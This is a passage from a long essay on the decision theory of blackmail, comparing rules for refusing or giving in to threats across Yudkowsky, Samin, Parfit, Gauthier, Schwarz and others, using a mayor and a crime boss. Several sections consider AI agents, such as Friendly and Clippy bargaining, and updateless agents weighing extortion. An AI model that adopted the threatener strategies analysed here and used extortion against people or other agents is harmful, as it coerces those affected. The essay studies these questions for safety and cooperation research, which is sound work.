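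Giving in occasionally saves the mayor a few points, but it also weakens deterrence. A boss who threatens an always-refuser loses 1, while a boss who threatens a mayor who gives in 4% of the time loses only 0.16 on average. If a reputation for ruthlessness is worth an extra 0.5 to him, he will leave the always-refuser alone but threaten the mayor. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), a forerunner of the present rule, raised the extreme form of this problem. The reader described "pirates", agents who settle every tie by doing whatever hurts the other side most. Any penalty, however small, deters pirates, but a boss with some real reason to be cruel needs a larger one.

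The 2013 post proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Yudkowsky noted that this principle rules out giving in to blackmail, since a boss who collects 20 does better than if he had made no threat. The post didn't use randomness, but giving in one time in 22 satisfies its principle. The boss then loses about 0.05 on average, though the mayor loses far more.

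The mayor also needs to know the boss's payoffs. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about them never to give in, and someone who knows a little to give in with a probability low enough to be safe. But the boss has a reason to exaggerate how much publishing would hurt him, because the more she thinks it would, the more often she can pay under the rule. If he persuades her that he would lose 200 by publishing when he would really lose 1, she pays about 91% of the time and his expected payoff is about 18. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in answer to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give agents no reason to lie about their preferences. In the mayor's case, the rule is wasteful and still gives the boss a reason to lie.

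Finally, someone who gives in only some of the time has to actually make the draw and follow its result. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee in financial risk analysis publishes, before his annual review, the probability that he will stay after each possible outcome: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a poor one and 50% after being put on a performance improvement plan. He gets an average rating, rolls a 6 on a ten-sided die and stays. His boss doesn't watch the roll and declines his offer of a cryptographic check on it. The mayor couldn't count on that much trust. Whenever the result of her draw is to refuse, she would rather ignore it and pay, so she needs something to bind her to the result, just as someone who always refuses needs something to bind them to refusing.

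### Making the demand again

This all assumes that the proposer makes only one demand. One of Samin's readers asked what happens if he can return after a refusal with a slightly better offer. Suppose the responder treats each offer separately, and the proposer demands $9, then $8, $7, $6 and finally $5, stopping when she accepts. Ignoring the tiny margins, he expects $8.33 and she expects $1.67, although no single demand would have earned him more than $5 on average.

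She might resolve to consider only fair offers after one refusal. He can then demand $9 and offer an even split if she refuses, which still gives him an expected $7.22. Samin suggests turning down every opening offer, explaining the rule, and making one draw when the other side has reached its final offer. The reader wasn't satisfied, because people sometimes have honest reasons to come back with a new offer. A seller's other buyer may have dropped out, or one side may have learned something about what the goods are worth. A responder who can't tell such cases from a tactic must either lose some good trades or let herself be exploited.

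The 2013 post has a related warning about demanders who can go elsewhere. Selling a buyer only half the paperclips he wanted, at an unfairly low price, doesn't deter him if he can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

The bound of 1/21 has to apply to the mayor's total chance of giving in across all the boss's attempts. If he can renew his demand every week before publishing, and she gives in with a probability of 4.7% each time, he has a 38% chance of being paid within ten weeks and an expected gain of about 7. She could prevent this by making a single random draw that fixes her answer to every demand. The boss may also demand more after being paid, since he still knows her secrets. If giving in once means paying him ten times, *G* is 200 and the bound falls to 1/201, or about 0.5%.

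### Punishing an idea of fairness

Another reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* wondered why the responder should settle for half when she could announce that she will accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. Someone replied that this schedule backfires. The proposer's best response is to offer her two-thirds, which she accepts only four times in nine, so she gets $2.96 on average. But she could use Yudkowsky's own formula with $9 as her fair share, accepting $9 for certain and smaller offers just rarely enough that the proposer can't gain by making one. A proposer who simply adapts will give her the $9. The formula protects whatever division its user considers fair, whether or not that is $5 each.

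The rule is attractive to a responder who expects the proposer to adapt to her schedule. Soto objects to Yudkowsky that the proposer can instead try to make her adapt to him. The proposer checks which division her schedule treats as fair and punishes her more the further it is from the division he considers fair.

Suppose the proposer considers $7 his fair share. He demands $7 from responders who agree, and $9 from those who think he should have $5. A responder who holds to $5 expects $0.55 from him, while one who adopts his standard gets $3. If she adapts to these payoffs, she will change her mind about what is fair. Demanding $9 costs him almost nothing, because Yudkowsky's schedule is so gentle. He expects $4.97 from each responder who holds out, when he could have had $5 by asking for it, and he gains $2 from each one who adopts his standard. The policy pays if more than about 1.4% of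 them do. The responder could use a steeper schedule, but that would waste more money whenever two people honestly disagree about what is fair.

Soto sees no general reason to prefer one level to the other. Someone who thinks the other side is one step less sophisticated should try to shape its incentives, and someone who thinks it is a step ahead should adapt.

Yudkowsky replied, as already mentioned, that sufficiently smart agents won't reward an opponent for being a step more sophisticated. If someone were foolish enough to keep picking higher levels in the hope of taking $9, he would refuse any offer below $9, whatever level they picked.

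Soto accepted that a superintelligence could adopt this policy, but he regards it as one more standard of fairness, so he asked why most superintelligences would adopt it. He added that it is also bad to be the one who turned down the last dollar, or who could have been more aggressive and found a few opponents willing to adapt. In his answer, Yudkowsky describes a policy that would work well if it were common, but he does not explain how it would become common.

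DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* gives a more recent version of the problem. Bob considers a program that lowers its demands if they are incompatible with Alice's. Alice then has an incentive to add a clause to her program that demands more from programs like that. Yudkowsky's rule removes this incentive as long as Bob's idea of fairness stays fixed, because demanding more gets Alice slightly less. But the rule deters Alice only if she expects Bob to keep to it. DiGiovanni doubts that even very capable agents could always predict each other this well. Bob's past dealings may have had lower stakes, and he may have changed his mind about other agents since then. Rational agents may also fall into several clusters whose members can accurately predict only each other.

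DiGiovanni also warns against explaining Bob's choice by saying that he doesn't want anyone to exploit him. It is better to ask what Bob expects to happen if he adopts a given policy, and why. A responder who thinks most proposers choose their demands by predicting her has a good reason to use Yudkowsky's rule. If she thinks they fixed their demands without regard to her, the rule only costs her money, though never as much as a dollar in the Ultimatum game. The mayor would lose 85.7 by making the same mistake.

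## Is it rational to refuse when the threat will certainly be carried out?

Suppose the mayor has a policy of refusing to pay, which is sensible because nearly all blackmailers leave refusers alone. This boss has threatened her anyway, and she knows that he will publish if she refuses. Refusing will leave her 90 worse off than paying. The philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier both thought that a person could have good reason to become a refuser, but they disagreed for years about whether that reason also makes it rational to refuse when refusing can only do harm.

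### Parfit's island

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) starts from the self-interest theory, on which it is rational for each person to do whatever will be best for himself. He imagines people who are transparent (unable to deceive one another) and who never do what they believe will be worse for them. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even at a loss to himself. The others could protect themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who ignore every threat, even when they know they will suffer for it.

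A threat-ignorer is an always-refuser, but Parfit's threat-fulfiller is only a responsive threatener. He will accept a loss to carry out a threat but not to make one, so he does not threaten people he knows to be threat-ignorers.

In the story, two such people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and makes the other his slave by regularly threatening to blow up the island. Killing him would not help, because his bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the slave a life worth living, because otherwise the slave would lose nothing by refusing.

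The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. His master will see the change and know that further threats are useless. There is a small risk that the master will make one anyway, but freedom is almost certain, so Parfit thinks the change is rational. If the slave could ignore threats only if he believed it was rational to do so, it would also be rational for him to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational.

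Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment that the former slave has changed. He demands a coconut the former slave has just picked, and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The former slave knows that the master always carries out his threats, but he refuses, and they both die.

Parfit concludes that the refusal was irrational, since it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for nobody. The man himself was not irrational, because he acted on a belief that it had been rational for him to acquire. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

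He gives another example, based on an idea of Schelling's. A robber says he will shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber may well kill the whole family even if he gets the gold. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and tells the robber, "I love my children. So please kill them." The robber can now get nothing from him by threats. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. In the same way, the mayor could be right to see the hypnotist and still have no good reason to refuse the boss.

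### The threat the master forgot to make

Parfit remarks in passing that the master has "foolishly" not threatened to ignore the slave's change of disposition. Suppose the master had bound himself to keep making demands, and to carry out his threats, even if the slave became a threat-ignorer. He would then be in the position of the boss who sent the video. A slave who changed would refuse the next demand and die. Since his life as a slave is still worth living, the change would be worse for him, and therefore irrational by Parfit's own standard.

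Parfit's case for becoming a threat-ignorer therefore holds when the threatener is responsive, but not when he is an unconditional threatener who has already committed himself. Parfit does not take the point further in the story.

In an appendix, Parfit considers what happens when everyone can change their dispositions. He thinks each person would probably gain by becoming both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, as long as others didn't do the same. But if everyone did, they might all end up worse off, because there would be a greater risk that someone would make a threat and the other person would ignore it.

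Once everyone ignores threats, the two dispositions are no longer equally useful. A threat-fulfiller gains nothing from his disposition and may one day make a threat by mistake, so he might do better to lose it. But a person who stopped ignoring threats would be open to exploitation by anyone still willing to make them. Parfit concludes that each person would very probably do best to become and remain a threat-ignorer, but he doesn't say the same of threat-fulfillers.

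The apparent victory for refusers depends on an assumption about threateners. Parfit's appendix assumes that, apart from the dispositions under discussion, people never do what they believe will be worse for them. Threatening a known threat-ignorer would be worse for the threatener, so nobody would make such a threat. Parfit admits that the assumption may occasionally fail, and unconditional threateners have deliberately made it fail in their own case.

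Parfit also remarks in the appendix that a threat-ignorer could be a special kind of threat-fulfiller, one who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. On this description, the slave's new disposition and the threat his master forgot to make are both vows to ignore the other man's vow.

### Gauthier on assurances and threats

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that a good plan can make an act rational even when the act is worse for the agent at the time. In his main example, two farmers would both do better by harvesting together, but one farmer's crops will be ready a week before the other's. Once the first farmer has been helped, returning the help would only make him worse off, because he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida and needn't worry about his reputation.

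If the first farmer thinks it rational to do only what is best for him at each moment, he will not return the help. He knows this in advance, so he cannot sincerely promise to return it, and his neighbour will not help him. Gauthier thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, including through the promises it makes possible. On this view, the farmer should keep his word.

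Gauthier's test is whether keeping a commitment leaves you better off than if you had made no such commitment. The commitment doesn't have to be the best you could have made. A buyer who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 should still pay the $100, if it is worth that much to him.

Gauthier applies the same test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. Whether you get the money is settled before you would have to drink, so Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational. Gauthier thinks you should drink, since you will be better off with the million and a day's illness than if you had never formed the intention.

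It is usually irrational to carry out a threat that has failed. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. The threatener needs the lane and would rather maintain it alone than lose it. Unlike an assurance, which has to be honoured if it works, a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. Carrying it out then leaves the threatener worse off than if he had said nothing, so doing it is irrational. A rational person who foresees this cannot sincerely make the threat.

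Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to make a threat, it was rational to carry it out. He now withdraws that defence. The threat may have been a good gamble, but when it fails, the threatener learns that making it left him worse off.

Gauthier thinks carrying out a threat can be rational. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliation may lose money on a particular occasion and still be rational, if the firm is better off than it would have been without the policy. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which, if carried out, would lose the threatener more than the whole policy could gain. He says very little about targets, only that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of "threat resistance".

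The mayor's commitment to refuse is more like a threat than an assurance, because it succeeds if she never has to act on it. If she has committed only to refusing this boss, refusing him fails Gauthier's test because she gets −100, whereas without the commitment she would have paid him and got −10. The boss's decision to publish also fails the test, because he gets −1 and would have got 0 if he had never threatened her.

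The results change if the mayor and the boss are both following long-standing policies. Suppose the mayor's policy has already deterred nine blackmailers, each of whom would have taken 10 from her. Without it she would have lost 90 to them and another 10 to the boss, which equals what she loses by refusing him now, so she passes if her policy has deterred nine or more. It makes no difference that she could have done better still with the discriminating refuser's policy, just as it made no difference that the buyer could have offered $50. The boss passes much more easily, because a single payment of 20 covers twenty publications at a loss of 1 each.

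Both sides can pass this test at the same time. A boss who has collected from one earlier victim would be rational, by this standard, to carry out the threat, and a mayor who has deterred nine blackmailers would be rational to refuse.

### Does a good policy justify a bad act?

Gauthier at first accepted that it was rational to refuse the coconut and die. He later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition to refuse had made his life go better. The master's fatal threat removes that reason, so the former slave no longer has to refuse.

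Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies by changing the story. Suppose that becoming a threat-ignorer once saved the man's life, because he would otherwise have obeyed an order that would have killed him. Now a rescue party has landed on the beach, and he will be free within minutes if he gives up the coconut. His disposition has still made his life go better overall, so Gauthier's revised view implies that he should refuse and be blown up. Parfit asks why he should keep acting on a disposition merely because it was useful in the past.

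The objection applies to both the mayor and the boss. The nine blackmailers the mayor deterred will not come back for their money if she pays now. The boss keeps the payment he has already collected whether or not he publishes. If giving way would damage their reputations and harm them later, that would be an ordinary reason to stand firm, and Parfit could accept it. But the test in *Assure and Threaten* also counts past gains that nothing can now affect. I find Parfit's objection convincing here, although it is less convincing for promises, where the person who benefited has some claim to be repaid.

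A similar dispute arose over nuclear weapons. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes an influential view from the 1950s that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that a serious threat to retaliate could be entirely rational. The philosopher David Lewis likewise held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires.

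Parfit answers that deterrence requires the intention to retaliate but not the act, since nobody retaliates if deterrence works. Even when a useful state does lead to acts, as it does for the man who takes the drug, those acts are unwelcome side effects. Parfit supposes that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does not protect his family, but it results from a disposition that does, so the view Parfit is attacking implies that burning them is rational.

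### Choosing an act and choosing an agent

Parfit treats the disposition and the act as separate, so that one can be good and the other bad. Logical decision theorists reject this separation when somebody is predicting the act. Yudkowsky and Soares, who list Gauthier's 1994 paper as a forerunner of their theory, compare an agent and an accurate prediction of it to two calculators working on the same sum, which must give the same answer if both work properly. An agent therefore cannot plan to pay when the time comes and still have an accurate predictor expect it to refuse.

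Schwarz accepts that such agents may do well. He objects that their defenders explain which agent to build, when the person facing the blackmailer needs to know what to do. An engineer designing an agent would consider how often each design would attract blackmail. But someone who is already being blackmailed, and can avoid ruin by paying $1, will be ruined if she refuses, however much her disposition to refuse may have helped her before.

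Schwarz's readers offered two replies. One was that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly and never threatens refusers, a refuser cannot receive the threat, so she never does worse. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. The other reply came from a defender of the theory in an online discussion, and a reader passed it on. The defender argued that the person receiving the threat may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination as he decides whether to threaten her, and that if she refuses, she is probably imaginary and the real person will be left alone. Schwarz said that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

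Another reader pointed out that functional decision theory recommends paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes threatens people without predicting their response. Suppose ruin would cost $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay $1. An agent following the theory then refuses only if fewer than one in 100,000 refusers would be threatened. Schwarz replied that such cases are still possible, and that he would pay in them.

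For the mayor, the corresponding limit is again one in ten. Her certainty that the boss will publish doesn't change this, because the theory's answer depends on how likely he was to threaten a refuser. If he would have threatened her whatever her policy, logical decision theorists agree with Parfit and Schwarz that she should pay. The two sides disagree only about threats that a policy of refusing makes less likely but doesn't always prevent.

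Schwarz also doubts that refusers are always the better agents to build. The argument for building refusers resembles an argument about Newcomb's Problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expects the person to take it alone. People disposed to take one box usually leave much richer. But Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a variation in which the predictor fills the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone now takes both boxes, and those who would originally have taken one get $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000.

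A reader objected that people constantly face situations like the original problem, whenever others decide whether to trust them, but hardly ever face the variation. That may be right about trust. But in blackmail, the variation corresponds to a threatener who seeks out and punishes known refusers, and a boss who wants to discourage refusal has some reason to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an agent should take such threateners into account when choosing its policy. This would answer the worry about which agent to build, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the mayor is simply choosing between losing 10 and losing 100. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

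### When the boss has to publish

Each of these views also applies to the boss after the mayor has refused him. If we judge acts by their consequences, as Parfit and Schwarz do, he should not carry out his threat, just as she should pay if she knows that he will.

The same standard applies to both sides, but only while they still have a decision to make. If only one side has been hypnotised, the other should give way by this standard. Schwarz says that people who have bound themselves no longer decide anything when the time comes to act, and merely carry out their earlier plan. So if both have been hypnotised, neither makes an irrational decision at the end, and we can only ask whether each was right to see the hypnotist.

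Functional decision theory can justify publishing for the same reason that it can justify refusing. Suppose mayors predict how the boss will respond to a refusal, and pay only if they expect him to publish. If enough of them would pay, he does better on average with a policy of publishing than by making no threats. An agent following the theory would still publish after a refusal, although doing so then gains him nothing. A defender of the theory who praises the mayor for ignoring her loss of 90 cannot criticise the boss merely for ignoring his loss of 1. The defender would have to argue that he was wrong about how mayors would respond.

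Gauthier comes closest to favouring the mayor when he suggests that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people. If the boss has no wider policy to uphold, he cannot rationally publish, so he cannot sincerely threaten to. The mayor is then safe without committing herself to anything. But this argument applies only to a boss who needs a reason to publish, and the boss in the video has had himself hypnotised so that he will publish without one.

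## Does anything break the symmetry, and in whose favour?

The hypnotised boss needs no reason to publish, so any better claim the mayor has to stand firm must rest on something else. Faville allowed that each side might have symmetry breakers of its own, and other writers have proposed several. An obvious test for each proposal is whether the other side could say the same about itself.

Proposed symmetry breakers also differ in the kind of fact they rely on. Some facts concern the structure of threats, so they bear on what any threatener or target should rationally do. Others concern which agents exist, what allies they have and how they tend to behave. These matter to the mayor only because they change what she can expect from this boss, or what either of them stands to lose.

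### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources. His example is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100 if either chooses it. One player can threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, and then defect when the other cooperates. Nobody would bother to threaten a rock this way, but a player who responds to such threats invites them and ends up worse off than a rock would. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

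A threatener can't use the same argument, because a rock that always chose Nuke would gain nothing by it. To profit, a threatener has to respond to the target, harming those who refuse and sparing those who give in, while a refuser can do the same thing every time. This is a real difference between the roles, but Yudkowsky makes an exception for agents who will accept a loss to punish a particular way of making decisions, and the boss in the video is one of them. The argument supports refusing responsive threateners, which a discriminating refuser does anyway. It doesn't settle how she should respond to a boss who has already bound himself.

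A threatener must also find out what the target values and what it can hand over, while a refuser can refuse without knowing anything about the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, describes several ways for targets to exploit this. They can misrepresent their values, pretend to comply while sabotaging what the threatener wants, or build up resources that are less useful to an extortionist than money, such as knowledge.

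But a refuser also needs some knowledge, because it has to tell threats from warnings. A reader of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* cautions against ignoring demands like "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Like the landlord's demand, these are usually warnings.

Being good at predicting the other side can be a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor gains, because it can make commitments that the better predictor will see and have to take into account. If an AI system could predict a person perfectly but the person could not see into the AI, only the person could make a visible commitment. This helps whichever side is easier to predict, so it doesn't favour threateners or targets in general.

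### Whose promise is harder to keep?

Threateners can point out that giving in weakly dominates refusing in the mayor's table. Game theorists often reject an equilibrium that relies on a weakly dominated strategy. One justification is that players may occasionally make mistakes. If the boss has a one-in-a-thousand chance of blackmailing a refuser by accident, refusing lowers the mayor's average payoff by 0.09 compared with being willing to pay, and it gains her nothing if he would otherwise leave her alone whatever her policy. The equilibrium in which she pays survives much more frequent mistakes, because the boss would still gain by blackmailing her even if she refused by mistake 19 times out of 20.

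However, this assumes that publication follows automatically from a refusal. If the boss can decide afterwards whether to publish, he has three strategies. As before, a threat that he drops leaves nobody worse off.

| Boss's strategy | Mayor gives in | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Make no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threaten, and publish if she refuses | 20, −10 | −1, −100 |
| Threaten, and drop it if she refuses | 20, −10 | 0, 0 |

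Giving in no longer dominates, because the mayor does better by refusing if the boss would drop the threat. The boss's plan to publish is now weakly dominated, because dropping the threat is just as good for him if she gives in and better if she refuses. Once we rule out publishing, she does at least as well by refusing whichever of his remaining plans he follows. So this kind of reasoning favours the mayor if the boss can still drop his threat, and the boss if he can't.

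The mayor can't restore the balance by binding herself in return. Against every kind of boss who can bind himself, the discriminating refuser does at least as well as the always-refuser. No such argument shows that the boss should be responsive, because he gets 20 by being unconditional with a mayor who discriminates. This is a real asymmetry in what is rational, but the argument for it assumes that his choice is independent of hers. A follower of logical decision theory would reject that assumption whenever the boss had predicted her. The argument is therefore strongest against a mayor who has no reason to think that her policy influenced him.

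A related argument is that once an agent learns of a threat, it is tempted to yield, because yielding then looks better than refusing. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* suggests that this temptation may be strong even for an agent that means to be updateless. Acting on the latest information works well in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent will probably do so by default. Other agents might also doubt that it would resist, in which case its resolve would not deter them.

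The boss faces a similar temptation after a refusal, when he would rather let the matter drop, but it is weaker relative to what he hopes to win. Backing down would save him 1 when he hoped to gain 20, whereas it would save the mayor 90 when she hoped to keep 10. However, she is tempted to back down only if she expects him to resist his own temptation and publish. If neither can resist, he will not publish, so she can safely refuse.

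The threatener may also have two promises to keep, to carry out the threat if refused and not to carry it out if paid, while the refuser promises only to pay nothing. In Shavell and Spier's model, the threatener can't bind himself to either promise. If doing the harm would benefit him, his success depends on whether he could repeat the threat after being paid, because targets have less reason to pay someone who may threaten them again.

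### If anyone might be on either side

Someone who didn't know whether they would be the boss or the mayor might choose a rule against threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* applies this idea to updateless agents. Even when such an agent could profit from a threat, it can reason that it was originally just as likely to become a target. If its decision is closely enough correlated with those of other agents, they are likely to refrain from extortion if it does, so it should never use extortion.

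*Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* gives a reason to start from equal chances. Every threat carried out has a threatener and a target. So for a randomly chosen agent, the expected harm from its threats against others equals the expected harm from threats against it. The essay compares this to a war in which soldiers kill only other soldiers. A randomly chosen soldier's expected number of kills equals his chance of being killed, even if a few soldiers do nearly all the killing.

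But agents can have different interests in a rule against threats even if, on average, they make as many threats as they suffer. Suppose one agent out of a hundred carries out a threat against each of the others. On average, each agent makes 0.99 threats and suffers 0.99. The other ninety-nine would welcome a rule against threats, but the agent making them would not, and the rule is useless without its cooperation. According to the essay, the argument fails when we know that an agent is more likely to be on one side than the other. The boss knows which side he is on. For the argument to persuade him, he would have to set this knowledge aside and also believe that his restraint was linked to that of people who might threaten him.

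The rule also has to be the one that such an agent would choose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* assumes that extortion destroys value overall. If both sides value the money equally, the payment cancels out, leaving only the losses from the effort of making threats and the risk of having to carry them out. But in the mayor's case, the boss gains 20 from a payment that costs her 10. If we put their payoffs on one scale, an agent with an even chance of being the boss or the mayor would average 5 under a rule that mayors always pay, and 0 under a rule against threats. It would prefer the rule against threats only if it expected more than about 9% of threats to end in publication. So the argument from not knowing one's role can favour threateners if they value the payment enough.

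### What each side stands to lose

The remaining proposals concern the circumstances in which threats are likely and the kinds of agents who make or receive them, not whether refusing or threatening is more rational in itself.

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* says extortion works well under three conditions: the threatener has much more to gain than to lose, the target has much less to gain than to lose by refusing rather than giving in, and the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener.

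| | Alice and Bob | Boss and mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's possible gain and loss | $1,000 and $500 | 20 and 1 |
| Target's possible gain and loss from refusing instead of paying | $1,000 and $9,000 | 10 and 90 |
| Harm to the target and cost to the threatener | $10,000 and $500 | 100 and 1, on separate scales |

The boss is in a better position than Alice because he risks so little for his prize, and the mayor faces the same ratio as Bob. The last row compares Alice and Bob fairly because both of their stakes are in dollars. For the boss and the mayor, the ratio of 100 to 1 is meaningless without a common scale.

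Having little to lose helps targets as well. If publication would leave the mayor 12 worse off instead of 100, refusing would leave her at most 2 worse off than paying, so she would risk little by being stubborn. But threateners look for the most vulnerable target they can find, and an agent is more likely to become a threatener if it would lose little by carrying out its threats. Targets have no such choice. We should therefore expect the stakes to favour the threatener in the threats that people actually make, even if they don't in general.

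DiGiovanni worries about artificial agents of this kind, and imagines a bargain between an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and one called Clippy, which doesn't. Yudkowsky had proposed a way for two such agents to avoid a fight when their ideas of fairness differ. Each first offers the outcome it considers fair, then a series of outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). They settle where their offers meet. Both lose something, so neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

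DiGiovanni points out that Clippy may decline to take part if it is very confident that Friendly will back down and doesn't think conflict would be very bad anyway. Clippy might reason that if it agreed to the procedure, Friendly would have less to fear from a disagreement and would demand more. Friendly could promise not to, but to trust that promise Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is hard to prove. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident that Friendly will back down, but says that this needs a separate argument.

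One commentator on Kokotajlo's work doubts that this sort of bargaining matters much between very capable agents. The harm threatened limits how much a threat can influence its target, and an agent strong enough to do great harm can often get what it wants directly. On this view, blackmail matters mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them.

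### When targets act together

The boss in the earlier example, who binds himself to blackmail ten mayors, loses only if all ten refuse. If the mayors can decide as a group, refusing is worth much more to them than it is to a single mayor acting alone. Faville mentions cooperation between targets as a possible symmetry breaker for this sort of reason.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers what would happen if Bob's $10,000 were split equally among ten people. If they coordinate perfectly, Alice can get less from any one of them than she could from Bob, but she has just as much to lose if the others retaliate. If they don't coordinate, she can threaten them one at a time with impunity, and the essay suggests that ransomware may work this way.

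Threatening all ten at once is harder for her. Suppose she demands $100 from each and will press the button if anyone refuses. Each person's payment is wasted unless the other nine also pay, so paying is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine will pay is above 10%. If the nine decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be more than 77% likely to do so.

Threateners can cooperate too, but without an agreement they tend to undermine one another's threats. Suppose that several crime bosses have the same secrets and each will publish them unless the mayor pays him 10. If publication is as bad for her as losing 100, she gains nothing by paying ten bosses and does worse by paying eleven. Each additional boss makes refusing more attractive to her, whereas each additional refuser makes threats less attractive to the bosses. The bosses could prevent this by dividing the mayors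 among themselves, but someone would have to enforce the agreement.

Targets have an enforcement problem of their own. Measures against extortion benefit everyone who might be threatened, so each target would like to leave them to the others. For example, according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and the United Kingdom keep to it. The essay also attributes the American refusal more to circumstances than to principle. Paying would damage American prestige and invite further demands, while a country that cared less about prestige might do better to pay.

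Samin is more hopeful about cooperation between intelligent targets. He says that punishment meant only to deter would not work on them. A reader replied that even a smart citizen shouldn't ignore such punishment, because the state has an interest in carrying it out to discourage others. Samin answered that if most people were smart, they would overthrow a government that acted unfairly instead of giving in to its threats. That may be true of a population that can act together, but the reader was asking about an individual in today's society. The mayor is in the same position as that individual unless she has reason to think other mayors will refuse when she does.

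### Punishers and factions

Third parties can protect a target by making threats more expensive, as the Archduke does for the Countess in *The Blackmail Equation* if he has the superior vantage over the Baron. A target can also commit to retaliating. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she carries out her threat. Carrying it out would now cost her $2,500 instead of $500, so the threat is worth making only if the chance that Bob will pay is above five in seven, up from one in three. But if she goes ahead, Bob will lose $11,000 instead of $10,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people may find it psychologically easier to commit to this kind of retaliation than to extortion.

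But the Archduke and Bob are themselves making threats, since following through would harm them too. Alice could therefore become an always-refuser and ignore Bob's button. The Baron could find a duke of his own who will shoot the Archduke, since the structure of the game allows threateners as well as targets to have protectors.

Targets may have an advantage because most people have more reason to side with them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the average agent is worse off in a world with extortion, but may be better off in a world with retaliation, because retaliation helps to keep others cooperative. The essay offers this as the reason people condemn extortion but regard proportionate retaliation as legitimate. It adds that opposing extortion as a practice protects even targets whose values hardly anyone shares, and whose fate might otherwise matter to nobody.

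Reputation gives less clear support. Someone who makes threats may lose future trading partners, but someone who carries them out may also gain respect, as members of the mafia and school bullies sometimes do. According to the essay, the effect is probably bad for the threatener in most cases, though this is "far from clear".

Vladimir Nesov, who has discussed these problems online, describes the conflict in terms of power. He sees a commitment as a computation that influences the world because something in the world acts on it, and others can defeat it by denying it that influence. Blackmail is partly a commitment to enforce a demand, and some people have the opposite commitment, to ignore blackmail. When the two meet, their supporters come into conflict. If one faction is more powerful, things will go badly, at least locally, for those who join the other. The two sides then compete to build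 and coordinate factions.

On this account, neither role has an inherent advantage. A mayor is in a strong position if the town's police and newspapers stand by blackmail victims, but not if the boss controls the town. Most people have reason to oppose extortion, so targets would have an advantage in recruiting allies if everyone counted equally, but a faction's strength also depends on its resources and organisation. Nesov's view doesn't settle what the mayor should have done if she refuses and her faction loses.

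### Is "no threats" the natural place to meet?

When several equilibria are possible, people often choose one that stands out, called a Schelling point, because each expects the others to notice it too. One participant in the online discussions suggests that ignoring threats could be a Schelling point for commitments, and that if everyone adopts this policy, would-be extorters may accept it and give up. An outcome without threats does stand out, since it is what would have happened if the boss had never taken an interest in the mayor.

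DiGiovanni thinks something similar is true of fair demands, because a wider range of agents will accept them and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric ideas of fairness. He therefore doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. But he adds that the range of possible minds is very large, and that agents with values different from ours may judge the risk of conflict worth taking.

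To converge on ignoring threats, agents would also need to agree on what a threat is, and they may not be able to work that out from the payoffs alone. Another participant compares two stories in which two people must divide some goods or lose them. In the first, both worked equally hard to produce the goods. In the second, an honest trader owns a cartload of silk, and a robber will burn it unless he gets a share. The payoffs can be the same in both stories, but an equal split seems fair only in the first.

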